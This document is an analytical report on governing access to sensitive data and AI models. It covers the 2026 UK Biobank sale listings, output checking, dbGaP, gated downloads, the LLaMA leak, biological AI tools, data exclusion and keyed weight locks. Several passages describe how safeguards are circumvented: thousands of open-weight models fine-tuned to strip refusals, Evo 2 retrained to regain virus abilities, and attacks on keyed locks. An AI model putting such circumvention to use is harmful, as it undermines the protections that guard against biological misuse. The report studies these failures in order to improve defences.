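UK Biobank recruited its volunteers between 2006 and 2010. They answered questions about their lives, gave biological samples and let the charity follow their health records. They also agreed that university and industry researchers anywhere could use the data for health research in the public interest. In June 2026 UK Biobank (2026) published its Oversight Committee's report on the sale listings, which also explains how the charity admits researchers.

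An institution must have a record of legitimate health research and must not be in a country under British, American or EU sanctions. Each researcher must belong to a recognised research organisation and pass a background check. The institution then describes its project and the data it needs, and signs a Material Transfer Agreement, which usually runs for three years and forbids it from selling the data or passing it on. These checks largely overlap with the strictest ones in the NTI framework for biological AI tools.

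UK Biobank replaces names, addresses, dates of birth and health service numbers with codes before it shares any records. This makes it harder to recognise a participant, but not impossible. A minister said the data on sale may have included people's sex, month and year of birth, sleep, diet and mental health, as Hallam reported in *UK* (2026).

After approving a project, UK Biobank relies largely on what institutions tell it. They must declare every year that they are following the contract and that everyone with access is registered. Staff also compare each publication with the approved project and check that its authors include the registered researchers. These checks can expose a team that publishes work outside its approved project, but not someone who copies the data and publishes nothing.

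### From downloads to a platform

When UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012, approved teams downloaded the data to their own computers. At first they received specific data for a specific question. From about 2016 they could also get broader datasets for exploratory work, so a typical copy may have become more revealing. By mid-2024, tens of thousands of researchers on more than 4,000 projects had received downloads. Their contracts required them to keep the data secure and delete it when the project ended.

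The charity began moving away from downloads because of the size of its data. It was having all 500,000 participants' genomes sequenced, which would produce more data than most researchers could download, so it set up a cloud service, the Research Analysis Platform, where they could work on the data in place. Four companies that had helped pay for the sequencing started using the platform in late 2020, and other researchers followed in September 2021. The genome data could not leave the platform, but researchers could still download most other data.

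In mid-2024, UK Biobank made the platform the default for everyone and extended the block on downloads to all its data, with a few exceptions. About 3,000 existing projects could keep the copies they already had until their contracts ended.

### The three sale listings

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was offering participants' data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 suspicious listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or publicly available summary statistics, but three appeared to offer records about individual participants.

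The first of these advertised records on all 500,000 participants, including their diagnoses. Staff posed as a buyer, received screenshots from the seller and traced them to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead researcher said that a postgraduate who was not registered with UK Biobank had used a colleague's login to export the data.

Staff traced another listing to Tongji Hospital after a monitoring company obtained a sample of the data. The lead researcher there similarly said that an unregistered temporary employee had gained access through a registered researcher's account.

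The remaining case is still unexplained. A screenshot in the listing contained participant codes that UK Biobank had given to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. But when the Beijing team obtained the seller's dataset, the data matched a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. UK Biobank banned the first two hospitals while it continued to investigate, and said it might revisit the ban.

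Much like the recipient-specific fingerprints described earlier, the participant codes let staff link a few rows of data to a project. Within three days of the warning, UK Biobank had written to three institutions. But the codes could not identify who had exported the data, so UK Biobank relied on the institutions' own accounts, which it could not independently verify.

It is also uncertain whether anyone bought the data. The minister said the vendor did not believe anyone had bought it before the listings came down. But Xianyu does not deliver data itself, and some sellers mentioned a separate cloud storage service, so a seller could have found a buyer through a listing and completed the sale elsewhere.

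All three listings involved Chinese hospitals, but the minister told Parliament that the problem was not specific to one country. He said Yale University's access had also been suspended over a data breach.

### Borrowed accounts

In the two cases with an explanation, UK Biobank had vetted the account's owner but not the person who used it, so more careful background checks on the registered researchers might have made no difference. The oversight report does not state whether those researchers shared their logins willingly. People in the same laboratory may share a login for ordinary reasons, such as saving a new student the wait for registration.

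UK Biobank added multi-factor authentication to the platform after its supplier reported suspicious activity, but a researcher can still read a login code aloud to a colleague. Colleagues can even use each other's physical security keys, which OpenAI requires of individual Daybreak users, although the owner would probably notice a missing key.

Institutions can better prevent this kind of sharing because they know who works in each laboratory. By banning whole hospitals, UK Biobank gave other institutions a strong reason to watch how their staff use accounts, but the bans also penalize colleagues who did nothing wrong. At the Second Xiangya Hospital, for example, UK Biobank planned to close every approved project, not only the one involved in the sale.

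### How the data left the platform

The platform blocked downloads of UK Biobank's original files but let researchers export their results, because journals expect them to publish tables and statistics. The sellers exploited this exception. UK Biobank believes they modified the participants' records and then exported them. For example, a user might open a protected file, delete one column and save the rest under a new name. The platform would treat the new file as the user's own work, even though it still contained a row for every participant.

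UK Biobank's rules forbade this, and researchers had to complete training before they could use the platform. But nobody checked the files that left it. The platform's supplier looked for unusual downloads only after they had happened.

UK Biobank already knew about this gap. In 2025 it had agreed with the government and NHS England that family doctors' records would not go onto the platform until it could check exported files. In March 2026, a month before the anonymous warning, the privacy campaign group medConfidential complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that the platform was operating "seemingly without output checking". UK Biobank was developing an automated system, partly because it estimated that manual checks would take more than 80 full-time staff. Meanwhile, it left the data already on the platform with less protection than it had promised for the doctors' records.

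### Secure research environments and the Five Safes

In a secure research environment, researchers analyse data in place and may take out only results that have been checked. Many such environments, including UK Biobank's platform, follow the "Five Safes", a framework that divides the protection of data into five questions. It grew out of work at Britain's Office for National Statistics in 2003.

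| Part | Question | UK Biobank's main safeguard before April 2026 | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is the research appropriate? | Review of each application | Use of the data for something else |
| Safe people | Can the users be trusted? | Background checks and training | Use of an approved account by someone else |
| Safe data | Could the records identify anyone? | Removal of names and other identifiers | Recognition from a combination of details |
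| Safe settings | Does the workplace prevent misuse? | Contracts, and later the platform | Older copies outside the platform |
| Safe outputs | Do the results protect participants? | Review of publications | Export of files that nobody published |

The five parts are meant to back each other up. At UK Biobank, an intruder with a borrowed account got past the checks on people, and there was no output check to block the export. Such a check would make it far harder to take the records of 500,000 people. The Oversight Committee expects it to make a repeat impossible, but that seems too strong, because a patient thief could still photograph the screen or hide small amounts of data in many ordinary-looking results.

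Output checkers look for copied records and for results that could identify someone. If a table shows one man over 80 with a rare disease in a small village, his neighbours may recognise him. UK Biobank advises researchers to merge small groups, or to round their numbers so that none is below five. Researchers must also calculate totals from the rounded numbers. Otherwise, a reader who knows that a study had 50 patients, and sees 49 of them in the other rows, can work out that the hidden number is one.

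OpenSAFELY lets researchers analyse health records in England without browsing individual patients' records. They write their code using made-up records, and the system runs it on the real ones. It publishes a log of every job, and trained staff check the results before release. Researchers built it in 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and soon used it to study the risk of death from the disease among about 17 million adults. Someone using a borrowed login would still have to get data out through code that others can inspect and results that staff check.

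This approach suits research planned in advance. It is less convenient for exploring unfamiliar data or analysing medical images, where researchers often need to look at individual cases. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that OpenSAFELY and similar services have shown the method can work at scale, but not yet for large AI training runs. They want researchers to use the most hazardous pathogen data only in secure environments that would also block the export of weights from models trained on it.

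Bloomfield and colleagues also list DNAnexus, the commercial platform that UK Biobank uses, as an example of an environment that releases only checked results, but UK Biobank's version allowed unchecked results out. The security of such a platform therefore depends on how each customer sets it up, so a reviewer would need to inspect the actual installation.

### Old copies and public code

A block on new downloads does not remove the copies researchers already have. UK Biobank had allowed about 1,500 institutions to download data before the change in 2024. About 700 institutions whose contracts had ended had not confirmed that they had deleted their copies. About 200 had exemptions that let them keep downloading, and about 1,200 projects with older downloads were still running in April 2026.

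Even a confirmation does not prove compliance. The contract lets UK Biobank audit institutions, and the Oversight Committee recommended that it start doing so. But an auditor who searches the computers an institution declares may still miss a copy on a former student's laptop.

Researchers have accidentally put some of these copies of participants' data online while publishing their analysis code, which journals often require. In March 2026, UK Biobank confirmed that this had happened "on dozens of occasions", according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*. The oversight report identifies GitHub as by far the largest site involved but gives no total and no method for counting. "Dozens" could refer to files, projects or removal requests, and it includes only the cases somebody noticed.

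These accidents have a different cause from the sale listings, so they need a different remedy. Stricter vetting would probably not have stopped an honest researcher from uploading the wrong folder. If the data never leaves the platform, researchers have no copy to upload by mistake.

### Closing and reopening the platform

UK Biobank suspended the platform for everyone on 23 April, at the government's request. In *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*, its chief executive told participants that the charity would limit the size of exported files and monitor exports daily. UK Biobank told researchers that it expected to reopen the platform in early May.

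A size limit is a weak defence on its own. Twenty bytes can hold a person's age, sex and main diagnoses in coded form. At that size, records on all 500,000 participants would fit in a 10-megabyte file, about the size of a few photographs. The Oversight Committee decided that the platform should stay closed until UK Biobank could check what was leaving it.

The charity accepted all nine of the committee's recommendations. Besides output checks and the deletion of old copies, the committee asked the charity to set up a dedicated security team, review how it admits researchers, and consider tougher penalties for them. The committee also wanted faster reporting, because the full board did not hear about the listings until a week after the warning. It also recommended research into how easily someone could identify participants, including with new AI models.

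*UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026) set out a plan to reopen in phases from September. At first, researchers would not be able to download results. Staff would then check a limited number of files by hand, and an automated system would take over by early 2027. The oversight report's more detailed schedule has that system ready between April and June. Only institutions that were up to date with their training, annual reports and deletions would regain access.

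The September date slipped, and on 22 October Collins announced that an independent security company had confirmed that the platform met its requirements. On 13 November, the Chinese news outlet Caixin reported in *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) that UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control national health data. By December a staged reopening was at least close. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited researchers to discuss it on 16 December but gave no date for their return to the platform.

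The long closure affected many people who had followed the rules. UK Biobank emailed 28,582 researchers about the suspension, which cut off analyses that were still running. Some told the charity that they might miss deadlines for theses or funded projects. UK Biobank extended all projects by six months and did not charge for storage, but it stopped adding new data. In July, its *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026) listed the next release as expected in the first half of 2027. Adding output checks before opening the platform to everyone would have required money and time, but it might have avoided this interruption.

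### What wide access has produced

The case for wide access is that it makes more research possible. According to Wikipedia's article *UK Biobank*, researchers had published more than 9,000 peer-reviewed papers based on the data by November 2023, over 3,000 of them that year, and the resource has 30,000 registered researchers in more than 90 countries. A small group of trusted partners could hardly have studied so many questions.

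Paper counts are a rough measure of benefit, because some of these studies will have little value and researchers could have done others with different data. But a large dataset helps researchers study uncommon diseases. If a disease affects one person in 5,000, a study of 500,000 people will include about 100 patients, and a study of 10,000 about two. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre argued that discoveries about cancer, heart disease and dementia depended on this scale and on access for researchers worldwide.

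Few participants left after the sale listings. By 22 May, 158 had confirmed that they wanted to withdraw, about 0.04% of the roughly 425,000 whom UK Biobank could contact. This suggests that most still accepted the arrangement, though some may not have read the message or known how to weigh the risk. Earlier news coverage of Chinese researchers' use of the data had led to slightly more withdrawals, 166.

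### dbGaP and the risk in pooled statistics

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs a similar archive, the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), which holds genetic and health data from many studies. A senior researcher applies for access together with an official from their institution. An NIH committee then checks whether the proposed work fits what the participants agreed to. If someone consented only to cancer research, for example, researchers should not use their data to study intelligence.

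At first, dbGaP controlled access to individual records but let anyone see pooled statistics, such as how common a genetic variant was among all the patients in a study. In 2008, Nils Homer and colleagues showed that these statistics could reveal whether a particular person had taken part. The method requires that person's genetic data from another source. At each genetic marker it compares three numbers:

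D = |y − p| − |y − m|

Here y is the frequency of a variant in the person's own DNA (0, ½ or 1), p is its frequency in the general population and m is its frequency in the study. A positive D means the person is closer to the study group than to the population. One marker gives almost no information, but the small differences add up across many markers.

Suppose a study has 1,000 participants and each variant has a frequency of 30% in the population. A participant's own DNA shifts the study's frequency for each variant towards theirs by about 0.0003 on average, while chance shifts it by about 0.01. Over 50,000 independent variants, however, the chance differences average out to about 0.00005, roughly a sixth of the participant's effect. If everyone in the study has the same disease, detecting that a person took part also reveals their diagnosis.

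The NIH responded by moving the pooled statistics behind the same controls as the individual records. In 2018 it concluded that the benefits of public access outweighed a small risk and made the statistics public again for most studies, but kept the controls for sensitive ones. The episode is relevant to output checks because a table without individual records can still reveal who is in the data. It also shows that a restriction can be temporary if the institution is willing to review it.

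The NIH tightened other rules in 2025. From January, researchers who signed new agreements or renewed old ones had to confirm that their computer systems met a detailed federal security standard. This makes access harder for small institutions, which may lack the specialist staff to meet the standard. In April, the NIH barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access data.

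A similar ban at UK Biobank would have kept out the hospitals involved in the sale listings. It would also have excluded every honest researcher in China, including the one who may have sent the warning, and would not have affected Yale. Britain has so far been more flexible. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), published in July, sets out what data holders that receive government funding should consider when researchers abroad apply for access.

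In 2025 the NIH also told approved users not to share generative models trained on controlled-access genetic data with people outside the project, or keep them after the project ends. The concern, which UK Biobank's Oversight Committee also raised, is that a model can memorise parts of its training data and reproduce them when prompted. An output checker can look for small numbers in a table, but can't tell what a model has memorised by reading its weights. A ban is easier to apply than a check, although it stops researchers from sharing harmless models.

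### GISAID and GenBank

GISAID, a database of virus genomes that opened in 2008, sets much lighter conditions for access. Users register under their own names and agree to credit the laboratories that supplied the data, try to collaborate with them, and not pass the sequences to unregistered people. These rules mainly address the fear among scientists, especially in poorer countries, that better-funded teams will use their data to publish before they do. The rules seem to have encouraged sharing. During the COVID-19 pandemic, laboratories around the world gave GISAID more than 15 million coronavirus genomes.

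But the organisation that runs the database can also cut off researchers' access. In March 2023, GISAID suspended the accounts of several scientists who had analysed genetic data from the market in Wuhan linked to many early COVID-19 cases. It accused them of breaking the rules on working with the Chinese scientists who had supplied the data. They denied it and later regained access. A suspension can delay urgent research, and critics complained that it was unclear who made GISAID's decisions. These are reasons to let suspended users appeal to an outside body, as with vetting for AI models.

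GenBank, which the NIH runs, has no such disputes because it has almost no conditions. Anyone can download its genetic sequences without an account, and software can search the whole collection automatically. GenBank also exchanges data daily with partner databases in Europe and Japan. It contains the genomes of dangerous viruses, including smallpox and the influenza strain that caused the 1918 pandemic. Restricting these genomes to approved users would now achieve little, since copies exist all over the world.

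Open data can also weaken restrictions that model developers impose. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data, and the model was poor at predicting how such viruses behave. Bloomfield and colleagues report that members of their team later fine-tuned it on sequences from viruses that infect humans, which made it better at predicting which coronavirus variants would escape immunity. They therefore focus on controlling new data before it becomes public, and would lift the controls during a major outbreak.

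### Misuse that nobody detects

The operators of all these collections can count only the misuse that somebody notices. UK Biobank had systems for finding exposed data online, but they did not detect the Xianyu listings. The independent expert who advised the Oversight Committee concluded that UK Biobank might never have learned of the listings without the anonymous warning. The sellers were also unusually visible because they advertised, whereas someone who passed the data privately to a colleague, a company or a government would have left no listing.

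The true number of leaks could therefore be close to the number of known ones or many times larger. Three known cases would imply about six leaks in total if each had a 50% chance of coming to light, and about 30 if the chance were 10%. UK Biobank is reviewing the platform's logs for other suspicious exports, but the logs go back only to mid-2024 and may be incomplete. They also cannot record what happened to copies that researchers had already downloaded.

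The same problem affects UK Biobank's statement that, to its knowledge, nobody has identified a participant without that person's cooperation in 14 years. The statement is encouraging, since academics who identified someone would probably want to publish. But an insurer or a blackmailer would have good reason to keep it secret.

It is also hard to tell from these records which access system is safest. GenBank is open to everyone, so it has no unauthorised users, and its operators cannot know what people do with the sequences. A collection with strict rules and good monitoring may report more breaches than a careless one because it has more rules to break and is more likely to detect violations.

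Random audits would give a better estimate. If UK Biobank inspected a random sample of 50 of the 700 institutions that have not confirmed deletion and found that five still held the data, it could estimate that about 70 did in total. The Oversight Committee instead recommended audits based on risk, which should find more forgotten copies for the same effort but would reveal less about how many remain.

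## What public model repositories and national AI platforms have shown

Public model repositories give out copies by design, and it can be hard to confirm later that copies have been deleted. UK Biobank is still trying to find out whether hundreds of institutions have deleted their old copies of its data. Hugging Face, the largest public model repository, hosts more than two million AI models, and anyone can download most of them without giving a name.

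### What a gated download controls

Developers can track who downloads a model by gating it, which means requiring users to register, accept a licence or get approval first. To download a gated model or dataset from Hugging Face, a user must log in and agree to share their username and email address with the owner, who can ask further questions. Approval can be automatic or manual. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the owner can download a report on who has access and can reject a user at any time, even after approving them.

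Rejecting a previously approved user stops further downloads but doesn't remove the copy that person already has. An automatic gate records that an account holder agreed to some terms but doesn't vet that person. With manual approval, a gate could enforce the user checks in the NTI framework, but the owner would have to carry them out.

Copies of a model may also circulate without the terms of use. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a family of Swiss models behind a gate that records each user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy. The weights are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people pass on copies, so someone who gets the model from another user may never see the policy.

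### The LLaMA leak

An application process did little to protect the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. In February 2023, Meta offered them to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. People shared them through BitTorrent, in which downloaders pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so Meta had no central copy to remove. Meta sent takedown requests to some websites and kept giving approved researchers access.

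Others built on LLaMA within weeks. One programmer wrote software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop. A Stanford team fine-tuned the smallest version to follow instructions for less than $600. Another group, led from the University of California, Berkeley, published only the difference between its fine-tuned weights and Meta's, so users needed the original LLaMA weights to run the model. This complied with Meta's licence, but anyone with the leaked files could reconstruct it. In July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to anyone who accepted its licence, including most businesses.

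A gate becomes less secure as the number of recipients grows. Suppose, in an invented example, that each approved recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking the file. With 50 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 5%. With 1,000, it is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

Better vetting lowers the 0.1%, but a developer who wants thousands of users would need each of them to be extremely reliable. A gated download can therefore protect a model shared with a few laboratories much better than one offered to a whole research field.

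### Copies and derivative models

Gated models now account for only a small share of downloads on Hugging Face. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. In a sample of the most popular models, gated ones had about 3.6% of downloads in 2025, up from almost none before 2023. Two-thirds of these gated downloads only required users to accept conditions, and the rest also required them to share information.

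Many people get a model from someone other than its developer. Together, three groups that repackage other people's models accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. Most of this work is useful. Quantization, for example, stores each weight with fewer bits so that a large model fits on an ordinary computer. But people download the repackaged copy from a different page. Meta gates its Llama models on Hugging Face, yet one of the ten most downloaded models created in the year to August 2025 was a compressed version of Llama 3.2 in another format. People who download such a copy do not pass through Meta's gate, so they do not appear on Meta's list of users.

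Derivative models also have derivatives of their own. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family relationships among 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants, of which only 18 came directly from IBM's model and the other 128 descended from two of those 18. If IBM had checked only the direct derivatives, it would have missed 88% of the descendants. It would also have missed any derivative whose maker didn't declare its origin, because the family trees rely on what uploaders report. Merged models are harder still to track because they combine the weights of two or more parents, which may have different licences.

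*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to remove their safeguards. A user who wants a model that doesn't refuse can therefore download one instead of doing the fine-tuning. The number of such models does not measure how much harm they cause, because people also want them for fiction, security testing or research on refusals. But because these models are available, a developer should assess an open-weight model as if its trained refusals were already gone.

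### How licence terms disappear

Most popular open-weight models have no limits on use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the 500 top models and found that 307 of them (61.4%) had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. About a fifth had rules on acceptable use, either in a custom licence or, like Google's Gemma models, in a separate policy. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, an open-source licence cannot exclude a field of work, so a developer who wants to ban weapons research must write a different licence or attach a policy that conflicts with the standard licence.

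Even when a licence contains restrictions, people often drop them. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, compared the licences of 1.6 million models with those of 140,000 software projects. When developers built a model into an application, they replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones 35.5% of the time. They kept licences written specifically for machine learning, some of which ban uses such as surveillance, in only 4.2% of cases, according to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026). Laufer and colleagues found a similar shift when one model was derived from another, for example from Meta's Llama 3 licence to Apache 2.0.

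A new label does not cancel the original terms, and much of the relabelling is probably careless rather than malicious. Either way, the next user sees no restriction. *Don't Trust the Label* advises rights holders who need compliance to also use contracts or gated access. These let a developer hold someone responsible, but only for the first copy.

### How many risky biological tools are open

The 2025 Global Risk Index from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe measured how open the most capable AI tools for biology are. Carter and Butchello adapted their misuse scenarios from this index. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the wider survey behind it found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, and that developers had released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Experts then assessed 57 of the most advanced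 tools in detail. They rated 13 Red, meaning high concern, and 15 Amber, meaning that each needs a closer look, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Some of the Red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic virus escape immunity.

Of the 57 tools, 82.5% had at least one open-source component, and eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the Red, or high-concern, group reflects accessibility as well as dangerous abilities, so openness itself helped put some tools there. The 61.5% figure therefore does not prove that developers are more likely to publish dangerous tools than safe ones. But eight fully open, high-concern tools are enough to weaken restrictions on similar ones.

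The same report cites another survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools, or about 11, had any safeguards. The report also contrasts Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo, which only selected researchers can use, with ConoDL, an open-weight tool for designing cone snail toxins, which scientists study as possible painkillers.

A one-off index goes out of date quickly in a field that grows this fast. RAND is building a successor that will track new tools continuously. RAND plans to publish summaries for everyone and reserve detailed assessments for trusted governments, since a full list of the most dangerous tools would also help someone looking for a dangerous tool. Developers will get a calculator for estimating the risk of their own tools.

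### Split access to AlphaFold 3 and ESM3

Some companies release only part of a model. Google DeepMind now lets the public query AlphaFold 3 and offers the weights for non-commercial download, but access was initially narrower. When *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024, scientists could use only a limited web server, and more than 1,000 of them signed a letter objecting that they could not check or build on the work. That November, DeepMind released the code and made the weights available on request. Other teams had by then begun publishing open models with similar abilities, so the restriction delayed open access to those abilities by only a few months.

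EvolutionaryScale offers ESM3, a general protein model, through an API and publishes a smaller version for academic research, according to Carter and Butchello. An academic with AlphaFold 3's weights could leak the full model, but leaking the small ESM3 would reveal nothing new because EvolutionaryScale has already published it. The disadvantage is that researchers can examine and modify only the weaker model.

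### Lessons from six case studies

The organisations in Carter and Butchello's six case studies range from a small foundation to US national laboratories.

| Organisation | What it holds | Who gets access | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small international organisation | A tool and data for testing DNA-order screening | Planned tiers based on identity, affiliation and reason | Staff time and legal fees |
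| Small foundation | Datasets for training biological models | Partners with an account and an API key | Licences that suit each contributor |
| US national laboratory | Biodefence data and design systems | Vetted collaborators; the most sensitive systems only on site, under supervision | Scientists' expectation of openness |
| International vaccine collaboration | Virus databases and models | Rules still in development | Governance and export controls across countries |
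| Funder and developer | Databases and foundation models | Everyone for some small models; an API with credential checks under consideration for others | Little guidance on rating risk |
| Another US national laboratory | A detailed model of epidemics in the United States | Federal agencies, which receive results in briefings | Few journals will publish the work |

Cost depends mainly on the size of the organisation. The national laboratories already had computers, lawyers and staff to vet collaborators, while the smaller organisations had to pay for hosting and for lawyers to write agreements. Several interviewees wanted standard licence templates, because contributors often set different conditions and somebody has to keep track of them. A shared template would save money, although the foundation found that one standard licence did not suit everyone who gave it data.

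Journal rules can put careful developers at a disadvantage. Most scientific journals and many funders expect authors to make data and tools openly available, and several interviewees had negotiated with publishers over what they could withhold. A young scientist who needs publications may have a good reason to release a risky tool in full. But journals can make exceptions. In October 2025, Microsoft and a biosecurity organisation announced tiered access to the data and tools from a study in *Science*, which had tested whether AI-altered sequences could evade the screening of DNA orders. If more journals accepted this arrangement, authors could publish their work without releasing risky tools in full.

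### Leaving dangerous data out of training

One interviewee told Carter and Butchello that a biological AI tool is simply a condensed form of its training data. If so, a developer might be able to publish a model's weights safely by leaving the most dangerous data out of its training.

Bloomfield and colleagues review two tests of excluding viral data from a model's training. Excluding viral proteins from ESM3's training data noticeably reduced its performance on tasks involving viruses. Evo 2 did similarly badly when trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms with complex cells, including animals and plants).

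The later fine-tuning of Evo 2 on human viruses undid part of that protection. Members of Bloomfield's team also tested the fine-tuned model on human viruses they had held back from its training. They measured perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next letter in a sequence. Perplexity is 4 for a model that guesses blindly among the four DNA letters and 1 for a model that always predicts correctly. The fine-tuned model had a lower perplexity than the original on the held-back viruses, so it had learned something general rather than memorising its new examples.

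This evidence about prediction doesn't prove that the model could design a working virus. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) for new data, to make the data for such retraining harder to get.

| Level | Data covered |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data, with no restrictions |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes |
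| BDL-2 | Data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species, survive outside a host or avoid detection |
| BDL-3 | Data on how viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, escape immunity or resist treatment |
| BDL-4 | Data on changes that make viruses with human pandemic potential worse than known strains |

Controls get stricter at each level, and the most hazardous data would stay in secure research environments. The levels are based on the assumption that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous than its sequence. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If larger models get much better at this, BDL-1 data will be riskier than its level implies.

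The scheme could also help open science. If outsiders can't get the data they need to retrain a model for harm, its developer has less reason to withhold the weights. For language models, a November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that filtering harmful topics from training text can prevent misuse more robustly than other methods, though the update describes protections for open-weight models as immature overall. AI agents may shorten the time this protection lasts. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, warns that agents may increasingly help users rebuild filtered abilities from published papers, public datasets and open-source software.

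### Locking abilities behind a key

A developer could instead leave an ability in the published weights but make it unusable without a secret key. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, built small Tiered Language Models that work this way. As published, the weights run as an ordinary public model. The key is a list of positions in the model, and swapping the weights at those positions activates the private abilities.

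The swaps affect about 5% of the weights. El Feghali and colleagues first trained both arrangements on public text, but let only the keyed arrangement change that 5%. The public arrangement therefore learned to depend on the other 95%. They then froze the 95% and trained the rest on private data through the keyed arrangement, keeping this total as low as possible:

L = L_private + β × D

L_private is the keyed model's error on the private data, D is how far the public model has drifted from its original behaviour, and β is the weight on D.

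| Private ability | Model size | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 650 million parameters | Steady improvement | No improvement |
| Following instructions | 650 million parameters | Win rate rose from about 50% to over 85% | Win rate fell to about 15% |
| 400 invented biographies | 180 million parameters | Recalled every fact | Recalled none |

The method can add as little as 5% to the computing needed for the initial training, although the public model needs about 6% more training steps to perform as well as an ordinary one. El Feghali and colleagues also built a version with three keys, each of which added a language to those available at the lower tiers.

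The lock withstood the attacks tested. In one, an attacker who knew half of the biographies fine-tuned the public model on them. The model learned that half but none of the other half, even after 100 passes through the data. Earlier locks, which used a password in the prompt, had failed after a small number of examples. In another test, an attacker with part of the key got almost nothing until they had more than 90% of it.

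These results are promising but limited. The models are tiny compared with those that raise concerns about weapons or cyberattacks, and the private abilities were harmless stand-ins. El Feghali and colleagues offer no mathematical proof of security. They also found that a simple check of the weights' sizes could partly identify the weights that the key moves, which might help a stronger attacker.

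The biography test points to another weakness. The attacked model learned the half of the biographies it was shown as quickly as a model that had never contained any. The lock hid what was already in the weights, but people could still teach the public model the same kind of thing. The lock would therefore protect an ability that depends on secret data much better than one that people can teach from public data.

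A key is also easier to leak than a model. The key for the larger test model is about 13 kilobytes, small enough to email. Everyone in a tier uses the same key, so a leaked key would not show who leaked it, and the developer could not make copies already downloaded require a new one.

### The case for open weights

These methods are worth pursuing because open weights have advantages. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, repeat each other's experiments and test safeguards without a company's permission. Bloomfield's colleagues were able to discover the weakness in Evo 2's data exclusion because the model's weights were public. Most of the fingerprinting tests described earlier also used open-weight models.

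People who run downloaded models gain privacy and independence. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records to a provider or accept the provider's rules on keeping logs. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, which makes a dangerous release so serious but also protects honest users from losing access. By contrast, Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 overnight when the company suspended it in June 2026.

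Open weights also spread the ability to develop AI. Longpre and colleagues found that companies' share of downloads on Hugging Face fell from 69% before 2023 to 37% in 2025, as the share of individuals and volunteer groups grew. Özcan and colleagues cite GitHub's count of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost double the year before, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. They acknowledge that direct evidence of the economic benefits is still limited. Longpre and colleagues also cite research suggesting that closed models have about 80% of usage even though open ones cost a sixth as much to run, so it seems that many customers value something besides price.

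The NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights. A year later, Özcan and colleagues observed that nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of them, but warned against treating this as proof of safety. Both points are reasonable, and they apply to different models. Most models on Hugging Face classify images, translate text or write ordinary prose, and restricting access to them would slow users down and prevent little harm. If a model could help someone make a pathogen with no countermeasure, a mistake would be permanent, so its developer should have much stronger evidence before publishing the weights.

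### National platforms

Free model weights are of little use to a scientist without a computer large enough to run them. Several governments now offer computing, data and models together.

| Platform | Who may use it | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, United States, from January 2024 | US-based researchers and educators, who apply with a project | Computing time, datasets and models from agencies and companies |
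| Genesis Mission, United States, from November 2025 | National laboratories and vetted outside partners | Supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models |
| AIKosh, India, from March 2025 | Registered users, with permission needed for some items | Datasets, models and development tools |

The NAIRR pilot has the longest record. By mid-2025 it had supported more than 400 research projects. Most of its resources are for open research, but a separate part, NAIRR Secure, is for work with sensitive data. The US National Science Foundation, which leads the pilot, selects projects largely on their merit and need for computing, so the process resembles a review of research proposals more than a search for dangerous users.

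The Genesis Mission puts more weight on security. In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, data and models in one platform, and to set strict rules for vetting outside users, cybersecurity and export controls. The American Science Cloud is the part meant to host and distribute scientific data and models. The department's early announcements covered funding and partners rather than discoveries. In December 2025 it announced more than $320 million in funding, and agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

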